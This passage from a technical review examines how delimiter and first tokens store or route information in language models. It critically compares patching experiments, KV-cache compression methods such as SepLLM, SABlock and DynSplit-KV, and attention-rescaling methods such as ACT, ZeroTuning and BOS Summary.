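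A third possibility is that the model fails to detect where one example ends and the next begins. A newline is a conventional boundary, while "#" or "&" could be part of the text. Stating in the instruction which delimiter separates the examples raised average MMLU accuracy by 14.2 points in Qwen2.5-7B, which fits this explanation, but by only 2.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B. This explanation overlaps with rerouting, because a model that misses a boundary may attend to the wrong example. However, it would only require the delimiter to mark the boundary, not to store information about the text before it.

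Missed boundaries between examples cannot explain all format effects either. Sclar and colleagues kept those boundaries constant in experiments on LLaMA-2-7B and still saw large changes in accuracy. On one task, adding a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" raised accuracy from 7.6 to 63.8 per cent. On another, labelling the sentences with letters instead of Roman numerals raised it from 36.0 to 61.4 per cent. On a third, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised it from 61.4 to 71.4 per cent.

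Finally, a longer delimiter shifts all the later tokens, which could affect how the model attends to them. Su and colleagues' experiment largely rules this out because they replaced one character with another. A merged token would shift the later text by at most one position per demonstration. But in the counting task, the commas add tokens to the list, so the change of position could contribute to the result.

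### An experiment to decide the question

Activation patching could test the rerouting account directly. The experiment would use two versions of the running example that differ only in the character after each of the two label words, a newline in the good format and "#" in the bad one. It would repeat this for many prompts with different reviews, leaving out any in which "#" merges with the next word.

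1. Run the good version and save the states at the two newlines after every layer.
2. Run the bad version and replace the states at the two "#" tokens with the saved ones, at one layer only.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and record the answer.
4. Repeat this for each layer, and compute the accuracy over all prompts.

The share of the lost accuracy that the patch recovers is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{bad}}{\text{good} - \text{bad}}$$

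If accuracy is 90 per cent with newlines, 60 per cent with "#" and 84 per cent after patching, the recovery is 24/30, or 0.8. This ratio is unreliable when the two formats have nearly the same accuracy, because a small error in the denominator can change it a lot.

Recovery before the first layer is always 1, because giving "#" the newline's initial state turns the bad prompt into the good one. The middle layers are more informative. If recovery stays high there, later tokens still depend on the delimiter's state. If it drops to zero after two or three layers, the delimiter has already affected other tokens, for example by marking "Review" as the start of a new example.

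The experiment also needs controls, such as applying the same patch at two other positions, like the last words of the reviews, to show whether the delimiters matter more than other tokens. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) used a similar design to study word-order changes in Hindi and Malayalam. It patched one category of tokens at a time and adjusted for the number of tokens in each.

Patching all positions before the last colon would give an upper limit. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) shows why this is useful. It added learned prefixes that changed a model's answers to logic problems, then used the same kind of ratio to measure how much of the change a patch removed. In a Qwen3.6 model, patching every token of the original prompt at layer 35 of 40 removed 80 per cent of the change. Patching only the words of the problem removed none of it, and patching only the position of the answer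 removed 5 per cent, so the effect must have depended on the other tokens in the prompt or on several groups of tokens together. If delimiters and label words share information in this way, patching either alone could recover little even if the rerouting account is correct.

A further control would use newline states from a prompt with different reviews. If these recover as much accuracy as the original states, the newline matters as a boundary marker or an attention sink rather than for what it stores about its own example. To test the third premise, the researchers could let only the last colon attend to the restored keys and values, while all other tokens still attend to those of "#". Recovery would then show that the final position uses the delimiter directly.

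*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) patches the five layers that a system prompt changes most and, as a control, the five it changes least. The control is sensible, but the test uses only ten coding questions per model, and a model passes if the effect of patching the most-changed layers is more than 0.01 larger than the effect of patching the least-changed ones. With so few questions, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

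Dictionary lookup is better material for this experiment than film reviews, where a model can often recognise praise without using the demonstrations. The performance gap between delimiters is also so wide in dictionary lookup that even a partial recovery would be easy to measure.

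## Keeping only delimiter and anchor tokens in the cache

If label words and delimiters hold what later tokens need from earlier text, a model should work almost as well when its cache contains little besides their states. Several methods use this idea to save memory and time. They also test it more severely than patching does, because they remove most of the other tokens' states from the cache.

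### Replacing demonstrations with a few stored states

Wang and colleagues ran the demonstrations of a few-shot prompt through GPT2-XL and GPT-J once and saved the states of selected tokens at every layer. They then placed these states in front of each new question instead of the demonstrations. The saved states can be reused because the causal mask prevents demonstration tokens from attending to the question that follows, so their states are the same for every question.

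Wang and colleagues kept the states of both the label words and the template tokens, because with the label words alone the models ranked common words such as "the" above all of the labels. In the running example, the model would keep the states for "Review:", "Sentiment:" and the label from each demonstration, and drop those for the text of both reviews.

One control supplied the same template tokens and labels as plain text, so their states contained no information about the reviews. Another kept the template states but replaced the label words with an equal number of random words from the demonstrations. A stricter version of this second control used whichever of 20 random sets agreed best with the full prompt. The table gives average percentages over four classification tasks. Agreement is the share of questions that received the same label as with the full demonstrations.

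| Kept from the demonstrations | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT2-XL agreement | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.90 | 100 | 56.82 | 100 |
| Template and label-word states | 45.04 | 79.47 | 55.59 | 89.06 |
| The same tokens as plain text | 38.77 | 51.05 | 40.83 | 53.45 |
| Template and random-word states | 39.96 | 48.96 | 31.51 | 49.03 |
| Best of 20 random sets | 41.72 | 57.52 | 52.34 | 71.10 |

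The comparison with plain text is the most informative. The tokens are identical, so GPT-J's advantage of 14.8 points must come from information about the demonstrations stored in the tokens' states. The comparison doesn't show how much of this information was in the label words, because the plain-text version also removes what was stored in the template tokens.

In GPT-J, the best random set came within 3.3 points of the label words. Choosing the best of 20 sets after seeing the results inflates this control's score, but label words may still not be the only good place to find the information. Label words had a much clearer advantage in getting the model to predict a label next. GPT-J's five most probable words overlapped with those from the full prompt by 75 per cent with label words and 11 per cent with the best random set.

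Accuracy is a weak measure here because it was already low with the full prompts. GPT2-XL scored 61 per cent on two-class film reviews and 15 per cent on four-class emotions, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Agreement with the full-prompt answers is more informative. Compression changed about one answer in five for GPT2-XL and one in nine for GPT-J.

The method made the models 1.1 to 2.9 times faster. The gain was smallest on film reviews, where the demonstrations had 18 tokens, and largest on news articles, where they had 151.

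### How SepLLM works

SepLLM extends the idea from few-shot prompts to any text. Chen and colleagues let each token attend to the first few tokens, to every earlier delimiter and to its nearest neighbours. If the method keeps *a* initial tokens and *n* neighbours, and positions start at 0, the mask for a token at position *i* and an earlier token at position *j* is

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j < a, \text{ or token } j \text{ is a delimiter, or } i - j < n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

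Where the mask is 0, the attention weight is zero, as with the causal mask. The same mask applies while the model processes the prompt and while it generates text. The model can delete a token from the cache once it is no longer a neighbour, unless it is an initial token or a delimiter.

Chen and colleagues use nine delimiters, including the full stop, comma, colon and newline. With one initial token and a window of four, the last colon of the running example could attend to the tokens between guillemets, where ↵ is a newline:

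```
«Review:» The plot is slow and dull«.↵»
Sentiment«:» Negative«↵»
Review«:» A warm«,» funny film«.↵»
Sentiment«:» Positive«↵»
Review«:» I loved every« minute.↵
Sentiment:»
```

Both label words are missing, although Wang and colleagues' method preserves them. Information about "Negative" would have to reach the last colon through the newline after that word or through a later delimiter. A program that kept only tokens exactly matching one of the nine characters would also delete Llama 3's single token that combines a full stop and a newline.

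### Results without retraining

The main tests of SepLLM used Llama-3-8B-Instruct without changing its weights. SepLLM kept the first three tokens, every delimiter and the 256 most recent tokens in the cache. For GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, the prompt contained eight worked examples with written-out reasoning. The MMLU prompt contained five examples.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with StreamingLLM, which keeps only initial and recent tokens, and with three methods that select tokens by attention. H2O keeps the tokens that have accumulated the most attention, SnapKV selects tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt, and PyramidKV gives the lower layers more cache space. As a control, they also kept every fourth or fifth token instead of the delimiters. Scores and cache sizes are in per cent. Strict scoring requires the answer in the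 expected wording, while flexible scoring accepts the number in other wordings.

| Method | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, flexible | GSM8K cache | MMLU | MMLU cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 77.26 | 77.79 | 100 | 65.72 | 100 |
| SepLLM | 77.18 | 77.18 | 47.4 | 64.68 | 44.6 |
| Every fourth token | 72.33 | 72.71 | 49.1 | 62.91 | 53.3 |
| Every fifth token | 70.43 | 70.43 | 45.6 | 62.33 | 50.2 |
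| StreamingLLM, window 380 | 71.42 | 70.89 | 47.5 | 63.39 | 52.5 |
| StreamingLLM, window 256 | 68.61 | 69.67 | 26.0 | 62.10 | 37.7 |
| H2O | 75.06 | 76.27 | 47.5 | – | – |
| SnapKV | 73.62 | 76.50 | 47.5 | – | – |
| PyramidKV | 72.02 | 75.82 | 47.5 | – | – |

On GSM8K, SepLLM answered about one fewer question correctly than the full cache did under strict scoring. Its advantage over the attention-based methods depends heavily on the scoring. SnapKV scored 3.6 points below SepLLM under strict scoring but only 0.7 below under flexible scoring, so most of the strict-scoring gap came from answers in the wrong format rather than wrong answers. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and a gap of 0.7 could easily be chance.

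The gap of almost 5 points between keeping delimiters and keeping every fourth token is harder to dismiss. The two caches were about the same size, so it matters which distant tokens the model keeps. On MMLU, SepLLM's drop in accuracy came almost entirely from the humanities questions, where it fell from 60.5 to 57.7 per cent.

The choice of delimiters also matters. With four common delimiters instead of nine, strict accuracy on GSM8K was 76.85 per cent and the cache shrank to 37.9 per cent of its full size. With only two, accuracy fell to 70.36 per cent, although the cache was hardly smaller, at 36.4 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from a few tokens. The table with these results gives slightly different figures for StreamingLLM and swaps its strict and flexible scores for the window of 380.

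### How much the delimiters had to hold

These results don't show that delimiters held everything the model needed, because the question, and usually the reasoning so far, would fit in the recent window, where the model could attend to every word. With a window of 256, StreamingLLM used about a quarter of the full cache, which implies an average text of roughly 1,000 tokens, most of it taken up by eight worked examples. The distant delimiters only had to replace those examples, which mainly show how to set out an answer.

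StreamingLLM, which drops the distant delimiters, scored 68.6 per cent with the same window, so keeping them added 8.6 points. Some of that gain may come from the delimiters marking boundaries or absorbing attention rather than from the content they store. The comparison with keeping every fourth token doesn't separate these roles, because arbitrary words are also poor boundary markers. Replacing each distant delimiter's state with an average over many texts, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas, would remove what it stored about its own clause but leave its other roles largely intact.

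A comma gathers information by attending to the words before it. Chen and colleagues suggest that delimiters collect information because they are so frequent that the model learns to give them large attention weights from other tokens. But this doesn't explain how delimiters collect information, because large weights from later tokens would only help to pass on what a delimiter had already gathered.

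A retrieval test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and asks the model about it. SepLLM found the needle in most cases, while StreamingLLM could not do the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that delimiters preserved the information even though the model had discarded the needle's words. But some layers had full attention, so the model could still attend to the needle directly there. These were the first and last layers in the SepLLM version of Pythia-160M, and the first two and last two in the Llama-3-8B version. The Llama test also used a window of 2,048 tokens.

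### Very long texts

A cache that keeps every delimiter still grows with the text. For long conversations, SepLLM therefore divides a cache of fixed size *c* into four parts: initial tokens (*a* places), delimiters (*s* places), a local window of recent tokens (*w* places) and an overflow area called the past window.

1. The model fills the places for initial tokens and then the local window.
2. When the local window is full, the oldest tokens in it move to the past window.
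3. When the whole cache is full, the model moves the delimiters in the past window to the delimiter part and deletes the other tokens there.
4. The past window fills up again, and the cycle repeats.

After the delimiter part is full, the number of consecutive recent tokens varies between *w* and *c* − *a* − *s*. The average size of the cache is therefore

$$\frac{w + (c - a - s)}{2} + a + s = \frac{w + c + a + s}{2}$$

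With *c* = 800, *a* = 4, *s* = 64 and *w* = 256, this is 562 entries. The delimiter part has a fixed size, so the model can process millions of tokens only by eventually discarding delimiters as well.

On a collection of books with 4 million tokens, SepLLM had a perplexity of 33.9, compared with 36.1 for StreamingLLM with the same maximum cache. On 64,000 tokens, keeping delimiters in the cache lowered perplexity from 37.9 to 33.4 in Llama-3-8B but only from 15.9 to 15.8 in Pythia-6.9B. This gap fits the differences between models in how much they store at punctuation.

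With the full cache, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 1,090.8 on the same text. Its training texts had at most 8,192 tokens, and its predictions break down at positions far beyond that. SepLLM and StreamingLLM avoid this problem by numbering tokens by their place in the cache. When Chen and colleagues switched this numbering off on a text of 20,000 tokens, SepLLM's perplexity rose from 8.8 to 174.4 and StreamingLLM's from 8.9 to 506.8. The full-cache result therefore doesn't show that deleting tokens improves a model. A fair comparison with full attention would need a model trained on longer texts.

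Delimiters did not replace the initial tokens as attention sinks in this test. Without the initial tokens, SepLLM's perplexity rose to 12.5, worse than StreamingLLM's 10.9.

### Training a model to compress

Training puts little pressure on a model to store a complete summary in a comma if later tokens can always attend to the earlier words. Masking those words during training adds that pressure. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), Mu, Li and Goodman added a few new "gist" tokens after an instruction and masked the instruction from all later tokens, so the model could follow the instruction only if it learned to store it in the gist tokens. *Anchor-based Large Language Models* (Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar mask to running text. In these models, called AnLLM, the anchor is either the punctuation mark that ends a sequence or a special added token, and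 later tokens can get information from the rest of that sequence only through the anchor.

Chen and colleagues used the SepLLM mask to train Pythia-160M from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. One of their tests was LAMBADA, in which a model must use the wider context to predict the last word of a passage.

| Mask in training | Cache | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 34.83 | 33.28% |
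| StreamingLLM, window 64 | 15.3% | 44.03 | 26.74% |
| SepLLM, window 64 | 25.4% | 40.08 | 28.97% |
| SepLLM, window 64, full attention in first and last layers | 37.8% | 33.41 | 32.80% |
| SepLLM, window 128 | 32.3% | 30.16 | 33.18% |

Adding delimiters to the short window helped, but doubling the window to 128 helped more and used less memory. The experiment didn't include a StreamingLLM model with a longer window, so it can't show whether delimiters were the best use of the extra space. In training, SepLLM's steps were about 1.5 times faster, and it reached the same loss as full attention with 28 per cent less computation.

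Larger models can also learn the mask after ordinary training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on long instructions for 500 steps and the instruction-tuned version for 200. With less than half the cache, accuracy on GSM8K was 55.95 per cent for the base model and 77.63 for the instruction-tuned one, slightly above the original models' 54.44 and 77.26. But the original models did not receive the extra training, so that training may account for the gain.

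These experiments show that delimiters can store information about earlier text when training requires it. They are only weak evidence that delimiters do this in ordinary models, because training with the mask may have caused the behavior.

### Delimiters as places to cut

Later methods assume less about punctuation. They use it to divide the text into meaningful pieces, but mostly keep words from those pieces in the cache. Their success can therefore show that punctuation marks useful boundaries, but not that it stores information.

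SentenceKV, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits a prompt into sentences at punctuation marks and stores a compact description of each one. For each new token, the model compares its query with these descriptions and retrieves the keys and values of the most relevant sentences. But *SABlock* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that whole sentences take up a lot of space. With only 96 entries in the cache, SentenceKV scored 52.0 on few-shot tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-text tests. Dividing its sentences into blocks of five tokens raised the score to 61.3.

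SABlock, which scored 69.7 on the same tasks, chooses the size of these blocks separately for each clause. It cuts the prompt at punctuation such as commas and full stops and scores each token by the attention it receives from the end of the prompt. It raises the scores in clauses that are important overall, which makes it less likely to break them up. The number of top-scoring tokens in a clause becomes that clause's budget. SABlock then looks for the largest block size that keeps at least 85 per cent of the score it could get by picking tokens one by one.

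Suppose "The plot is slow and dull" has token scores of 1, 2, 1, 5, 1 and 4, and the budget is four tokens. The four highest-scoring individual tokens total 12. With blocks of four, SABlock would keep "The plot is slow", which totals 9, or 75 per cent of 12, so this size fails. With blocks of three, it would keep "slow and dull" and use the remaining place for "plot". The total is again 12, so SABlock uses blocks of three.

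Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on all 16 LongBench tasks with 128 cache entries:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 37.11 | 48.03 |
| SABlock | 33.10 | 43.62 |
| ChunkKV (fixed-size blocks) | 32.96 | 43.36 |
| SnapKV (single tokens) | 32.89 | 43.26 |
| SentenceKV | 32.30 | 41.86 |

Blocks that followed punctuation scored less than 0.3 points higher on average than fixed-size blocks. SentenceKV's averages are lower largely because of TREC, a few-shot test of classifying questions by type, where it scored 47.5 per cent in Mistral-7B and SABlock scored 69.0. This is possibly because a question mark separates each TREC question from its label, so the model may retrieve a question without the label that makes it a useful example.

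SemantiCache combines cutting with storage. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SemantiCache*, keep the states of nine delimiters unchanged and merge similar tokens between them. Within each clause, the method starts a group with the first free token and adds every later one whose key points in nearly the same direction. It averages the keys and values in each group. One merged entry would then receive too little attention, so the method adds the logarithm of the group size *m* to its score:

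$$\exp\left(\frac{q \cdot \hat{k}}{\sqrt{d}} + \log m\right) = m \, \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot \hat{k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *k̂* is the average key. An entry that replaces three tokens thus counts three times in the softmax.

Llama-3-8B scored 30.01 on LongBench when SemantiCache kept 20 per cent of the cache, compared with 34.88 with the full cache. Cutting the text every 64 tokens instead of at delimiters lowered the score to 28.22, and not cutting it at all lowered it to 26.94. Part of the difference between delimiter cuts and 64-token cuts may come from length, since most clauses are much shorter than 64 tokens. A fairer control would use random cuts that produce pieces as short as the clauses.

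### When punctuation is a poor guide

In prose, a full stop usually ends a thought. In code, it may join an object to a function, and a table may contain no sentences at all. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynSplit-KV*, argue that a fixed list of delimiters therefore suits some texts and fails on others. To measure the importance of a delimiter at position *i*, they use the attention of the eight tokens after it:

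$$s_i = \text{mean}\left(\sum_{k \in \text{last } 128} \alpha_{qk} - \sum_{k \in \text{earlier}} \alpha_{qk}\right)$$

The mean covers all layers, all heads and the eight tokens *q* after the delimiter. If 0.7 of these tokens' attention goes to the roughly 128 tokens up to the delimiter and 0.2 goes to everything earlier, the score is 0.5. A high score means the text after the delimiter relies mainly on its recent context.

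The importance of the same delimiter differed by up to 54.5 per cent between code and prose and 49.1 per cent between models, although the introduction gives 45 and 24 per cent. The measure has a flaw that could inflate the differences between models. For delimiters far enough into the text, the earlier region includes the first token, which is often a strong attention sink. All delimiters would therefore score lower in a model with a stronger sink, regardless of how well they marked boundaries.

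DynSplit-KV uses these scores to decide where to cut the text. Among the delimiters near the desired piece length, it picks the one that best combines importance with closeness to that length. For each new token, it then selects the most relevant pieces. Ye and colleagues tested it on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their main comparison on nine LongBench datasets, DynSplit-KV averaged 42.64 with 10 per cent of the cache, compared with 42.72 for the full cache. A version that differed only in splitting the text as SentenceKV does averaged 31.64.

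The pattern of losses doesn't fit their explanation well. If fixed punctuation failed because it suits only prose, the losses should be largest on code. The table shows how much of the full-cache score the SentenceKV version lost:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Full cache | SentenceKV splitting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMQA | Questions on several documents | 26.97 | 12.10 | 55% |
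| HotpotQA | Questions on several documents | 43.72 | 19.77 | 55% |
| Qasper | Questions on one document | 32.91 | 16.45 | 50% |
| LCC | Code | 55.18 | 44.61 | 19% |
| RepoBench-P | Code | 53.94 | 46.21 | 14% |
| GovReport | Summaries | 32.59 | 30.79 | 6% |

The worst results are on prose, but in Chen, Liu and colleagues' tests on another version of Mistral-7B, the complete SentenceKV method lost only about 7 per cent on 2WikiMQA and under 1 per cent on HotpotQA, even with just 128 entries. The large losses probably come from combining sentence splitting with a selection method designed for pieces of more even length. Ye and colleagues' own ablations support this explanation, since removing DynSplit-KV's length control lowered average accuracy by more than 22 per cent.

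The evidence that the ranking of delimiters matters is better. When the researchers reversed the order of importance and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell by up to 28.6 per cent on some datasets. This shows that a bad ranking lowers accuracy, but not that each kind of text needs its own ranking. Testing that would require taking weights measured on prose and applying them to code. It would also help to reformat the same documents, for example by replacing newlines with vertical bars, and see whether a method with a fixed list of delimiters loses more accuracy than one that adapts.

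Another option is to ignore punctuation altogether. Tian, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place*, object to fixed compression rules in general and propose a method called GraceKV. It follows how the model's states change from token to token and cuts where they change direction. The basic measure is

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \cos(\delta_{i,-},\, \delta_{i,+})$$

where *δ₋* is the change leading up to token *i* and *δ₊* the change after it. If the states continue in the same direction, *κ* is 0, and if they reverse, it is 2. GraceKV also favours cuts at tokens that the model found surprising. The method keeps the most recent tokens and a few especially valuable ones exactly, and at first leaves everything else out of the cache. It then repeatedly makes the change with the greatest estimated benefit for the space it takes, until the cache is full. Each change either adds a missing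 piece as a single averaged entry or splits a piece already in the cache into finer ones, so some pieces may never get an entry.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GraceKV had the best score in 25 of 32 combinations of task and cache size. The eight competing methods didn't include SepLLM, SentenceKV or any other delimiter-based method, so the results don't show that cutting at changes of direction is better than cutting at punctuation. Removing the cuts at changes of direction lowered summarisation scores, which were about 13 to 16, by 0.14 to 0.70 points in the Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GraceKV also takes about 2.35 seconds to organise the cache after reading a prompt, which is longer than the time it saves on a single short answer, whereas finding commas and full stops takes almost no time.

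## Rescaling attention on sinks and anchors in a trained model

A gentler alternative to deleting tokens is to keep them all and change how much attention some of them receive. The basic operation multiplies the attention weight on a chosen token by a factor γ and then renormalises, so that the weights add up to 1 again. It leaves the model's learned parameters alone. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, write the new weights as

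$$a'_0 = \frac{\gamma a_0}{D}, \qquad a'_i = \frac{a_i}{D}, \qquad D = 1 + (\gamma - 1)\,a_0$$

where *a₀* is the weight on the chosen token and *aᵢ* the weight on any other. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to a sink, 0.3 to "loved" and 0.1 to "minute". Halving the sink's weight leaves a total of 0.7, and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. "Loved" still has three times the weight of "minute". The head now reads more content, but the change has not helped it choose between the two words.

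If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output keeps its direction and becomes 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as long. Han and colleagues describe a factor below 1 as sharpening the attention on the remaining tokens and a factor above 1 as flattening it. In this example, the difference between two remaining weights does grow, from 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to 0.29, but their ratio stays the same. Attention could only become sharper in relative terms in later layers, which receive altered states and may compute different weights from them.

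Rescaling has the most effect on tokens that already get a lot of attention, which makes sinks convenient targets. Halving a weight of 0.6 raises the other weights by 43 per cent, while halving a weight of 0.1 raises them by only 5 per cent.

### ACT: turning down the later sinks

In *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) count a token as a sink in a head if its average attention weight is more than five times 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of tokens. They applied this test to Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 prompts from each of 18 datasets. The first token accounted for 48.2 per cent of the sinks, full stops for 28.5 per cent and newlines for 18.9 per cent. Most of the rest were template tokens, such as the colon, "Answer" and "iment" (the end of "Sentiment").

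Their method, the Attention Calibration Technique (ACT), works on the sinks after the first token:

1. It finds these sinks in each new prompt.
2. It multiplies their weights by 0.4.
3. It divides the freed weight among the tokens that are not sinks, in proportion to the weights they already have.

For example, a head might give 0.5 of its attention to the first token, 0.3 to a newline, and 0.15 and 0.05 to two words. Reducing the newline's weight to 0.12 frees 0.18. If the first token's weight stays the same, the words' weights rise to 0.285 and 0.095, nearly double, and stay in a 3:1 ratio.

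ACT rescales attention only in selected heads. Yu and colleagues changed one head at a time, from the third layer to the second-last, and measured accuracy on labelled questions. On MMLU, accuracy rose for more than 76.8 per cent of the heads, but changing one head lowered it by as much as 0.39 points. ACT leaves out the heads in which the change does not help, so its success doesn't contradict the evidence that some models store information at punctuation. If a head relies on information stored at a full stop, changing it should not improve accuracy, and ACT should leave its attention weights as they were.

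The selection takes a lot of data and computation. Llama-2-7B has 928 heads in those layers, so with the standard sample of 1,000 questions per dataset, one dataset requires about 928,000 model runs. Smaller samples did badly. With 300 questions, ACT scored 46.50 per cent on MMLU, the same as the unmodified model, compared with 46.82 per cent with 1,000 questions.

The table shows the average gain in percentage points on seven multiple-choice and seven classification datasets. Yu and colleagues used prompts without demonstrations to select the heads, even for the tests with five demonstrations.

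| Model | Multiple choice, no demonstrations | Classification, no demonstrations | Multiple choice, five demonstrations | Classification, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.8 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Llama-30B | 7.3 | 4.1 | – | – |

These averages come from the scores on the individual datasets. Three of the paper's own classification averages don't match those scores, including the one for Llama-30B, which the paper gives as 5.1.

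A few datasets account for much of the improvement. In Llama-2-13B-chat, COPA accounted for two-thirds of the total multiple-choice gain, and TREC and CB together accounted for 90 per cent of the classification gain. Llama-30B gained most on AGNews, where it rose from 64.4 to 80.5 per cent. The much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat scored 78.2 per cent on AGNews without rescaling, so the larger model's low initial score was probably due to something other than a lack of knowledge.

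On MMLU, Yu and colleagues also compared ways of moving the attention weight. Spreading the freed weight evenly over the tokens gave 46.49 per cent, no better than leaving the model unchanged, and giving it only to the answer choices gave 45.24. Reversing ACT, so that weight moves towards the sinks, gave 46.21. The direction of the change and preserving the ratios between content tokens both seem to matter, but all the differences are small.

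### ZeroTuning: turning the first token up or down

ZeroTuning scales only the first token's attention weight, either up or down. For each task, Han and colleagues set the scaling factor γ to 1.5 in one head at a time and recorded whether accuracy rose or fell. They kept the larger of these two groups of heads, and normally changed only the top 40 per cent of the heads they had identified. They searched for the value of γ that gave the highest accuracy on 500 labelled examples.

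The reported search time is four to five minutes on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B. Testing all 1,024 heads on all 500 examples in that time would require about 1,900 runs a second, which seems too fast for a model of this size, so the profiling may have used fewer examples. Once the settings are fixed, the method adds almost no computation when the model runs.

It also works with fast attention software such as FlashAttention, which never stores the attention weights and therefore can't run ACT as designed. There, Han and colleagues multiply the first token's key by γ instead. This multiplies its score *z₀*, so the weight before renormalisation changes by a factor of

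$$\exp\big((\gamma - 1)\,z_0\big)$$

With *z₀* = 4 and γ = 1.5, the factor is 7.4, but with a negative score, the same γ would lower the weight. The gains were similar within a moderate range, but accuracy fell sharply outside it.

The main tests used prompts without demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven datasets of each type.

| Model | Classification, before | Classification, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
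|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 71.4 | 58.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.1 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 67.7 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 62.2 |

In multi-turn conversation, which GPT-4 graded out of 10, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 7.80 to 7.97 and Llama-2-13B-Chat from 6.65 to 6.92.

There is no universally good setting. The next table shows what each stage of tuning added for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

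| Setting | Classification | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| γ = 2 in all heads | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| γ = 0.6 in all heads | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Best γ for each dataset, all heads | 64.6 | 60.5 |
| Best γ and heads for each dataset | 71.4 | 61.5 |

Multiplying attention on the first token by a fixed factor of 0.6 lowered accuracy on film reviews (SST-2) from 73.2 to 53.8 per cent, whereas a factor of 2 raised it to 86.2 per cent. Most of the benefit in classification therefore comes from fitting the heads to each task. At extreme factors, the model repeated itself in loops when the first token received almost no attention, and stopped following complex instructions when it received far too much.

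To test whether the first token is special, Han and colleagues also rescaled attention to the second, third, middle and last tokens. Rescaling the first token gave the largest and most stable gains. However, the other positions usually receive much less attention, so the same factor changes the head's output much less. A fairer control would move the same amount of attention weight at every position.

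#### Where the gains come from

Many of ZeroTuning's largest gains are on tasks where the unmodified model scored too low for poor judgement alone to explain. Qwen-2-7B scored 13.0 per cent at classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. ZeroTuning raised its score to 54.4 per cent. The unmodified Llama model sometimes answered "neutral" when the prompt offered only "positive" and "negative". Han and colleagues note that ZeroTuning reduces such invalid answers, as adding demonstrations to the prompt does.

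If ZeroTuning mainly fixes the form of the answer, it should help less once the prompt shows that form. This happened on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, where the gain was 12.8 points without demonstrations, 2.0 with one and 1.6 with two. With two demonstrations, the unmodified model scored 83.4 per cent, slightly above the 82.4 per cent that ZeroTuning reached without demonstrations after tuning on 500 labelled examples. On AQUA, a set of mathematics problems, the gain instead rose from 4.7 points without demonstrations to 7.1 with two.

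Han and colleagues also found that ZeroTuning corrected more than 80 per cent of the film-review errors in which the model's confidence was below 0.5, and almost none of the most confident ones. They conclude that ZeroTuning brings out knowledge the model already has, but any method that shifts the answers will flip uncertain ones first. The analysis covered only answers that were initially wrong, so it doesn't show how many uncertain correct answers became wrong.

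### Changing what the first token holds

*SinkTrack* (2026) injects information about the context into the first token once, before the model starts to answer, instead of changing the attention weight on that token. *Summarize Before You Speak with ARACH* (2026) adds a hub that gathers context and redirects attention, and reports consistent gains in language modelling with modest overhead.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own attention to put information about the prompt into the first token. It lifts the causal mask for that token in one layer while the model reads the prompt, so the token's new state becomes a weighted mixture of the whole prompt. Later tokens can then get this information from a position they already attend to. In this report's terms, the method tries to turn a sink into an anchor. Afterwards, the first token attracted less attention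 and content tokens received more.

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with ZeroTuning and SinkTrack on models that accept both images and text. They prompted the models to reason step by step with all three methods. The scores are average accuracies in per cent on four benchmarks.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | With ZeroTuning | With SinkTrack | With BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
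| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.95 | 72.62 | 73.98 | 73.86 | 74.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.29 | 77.26 | 74.82 | 74.62 | 78.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.58 | 66.96 | 65.56 | 65.83 | 68.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.25 | 72.69 | 71.49 | 71.23 | 73.88 |

ZeroTuning and SinkTrack lowered the average in three of the four models. ZeroTuning's losses are odd, because the five factors that Zhu and colleagues tried included 1, which changes nothing. Either the factor that looked best in tuning did worse on the test questions, or the runs differed in some other way. BOS Summary's advantage over the step-by-step prompt is 1.2 to 1.7 points, similar to the standard deviations that Zhu and colleagues report. They also mention that the paper on a related method, OutRo, found only marginal gains on video and audio questions from lifting the mask alone.

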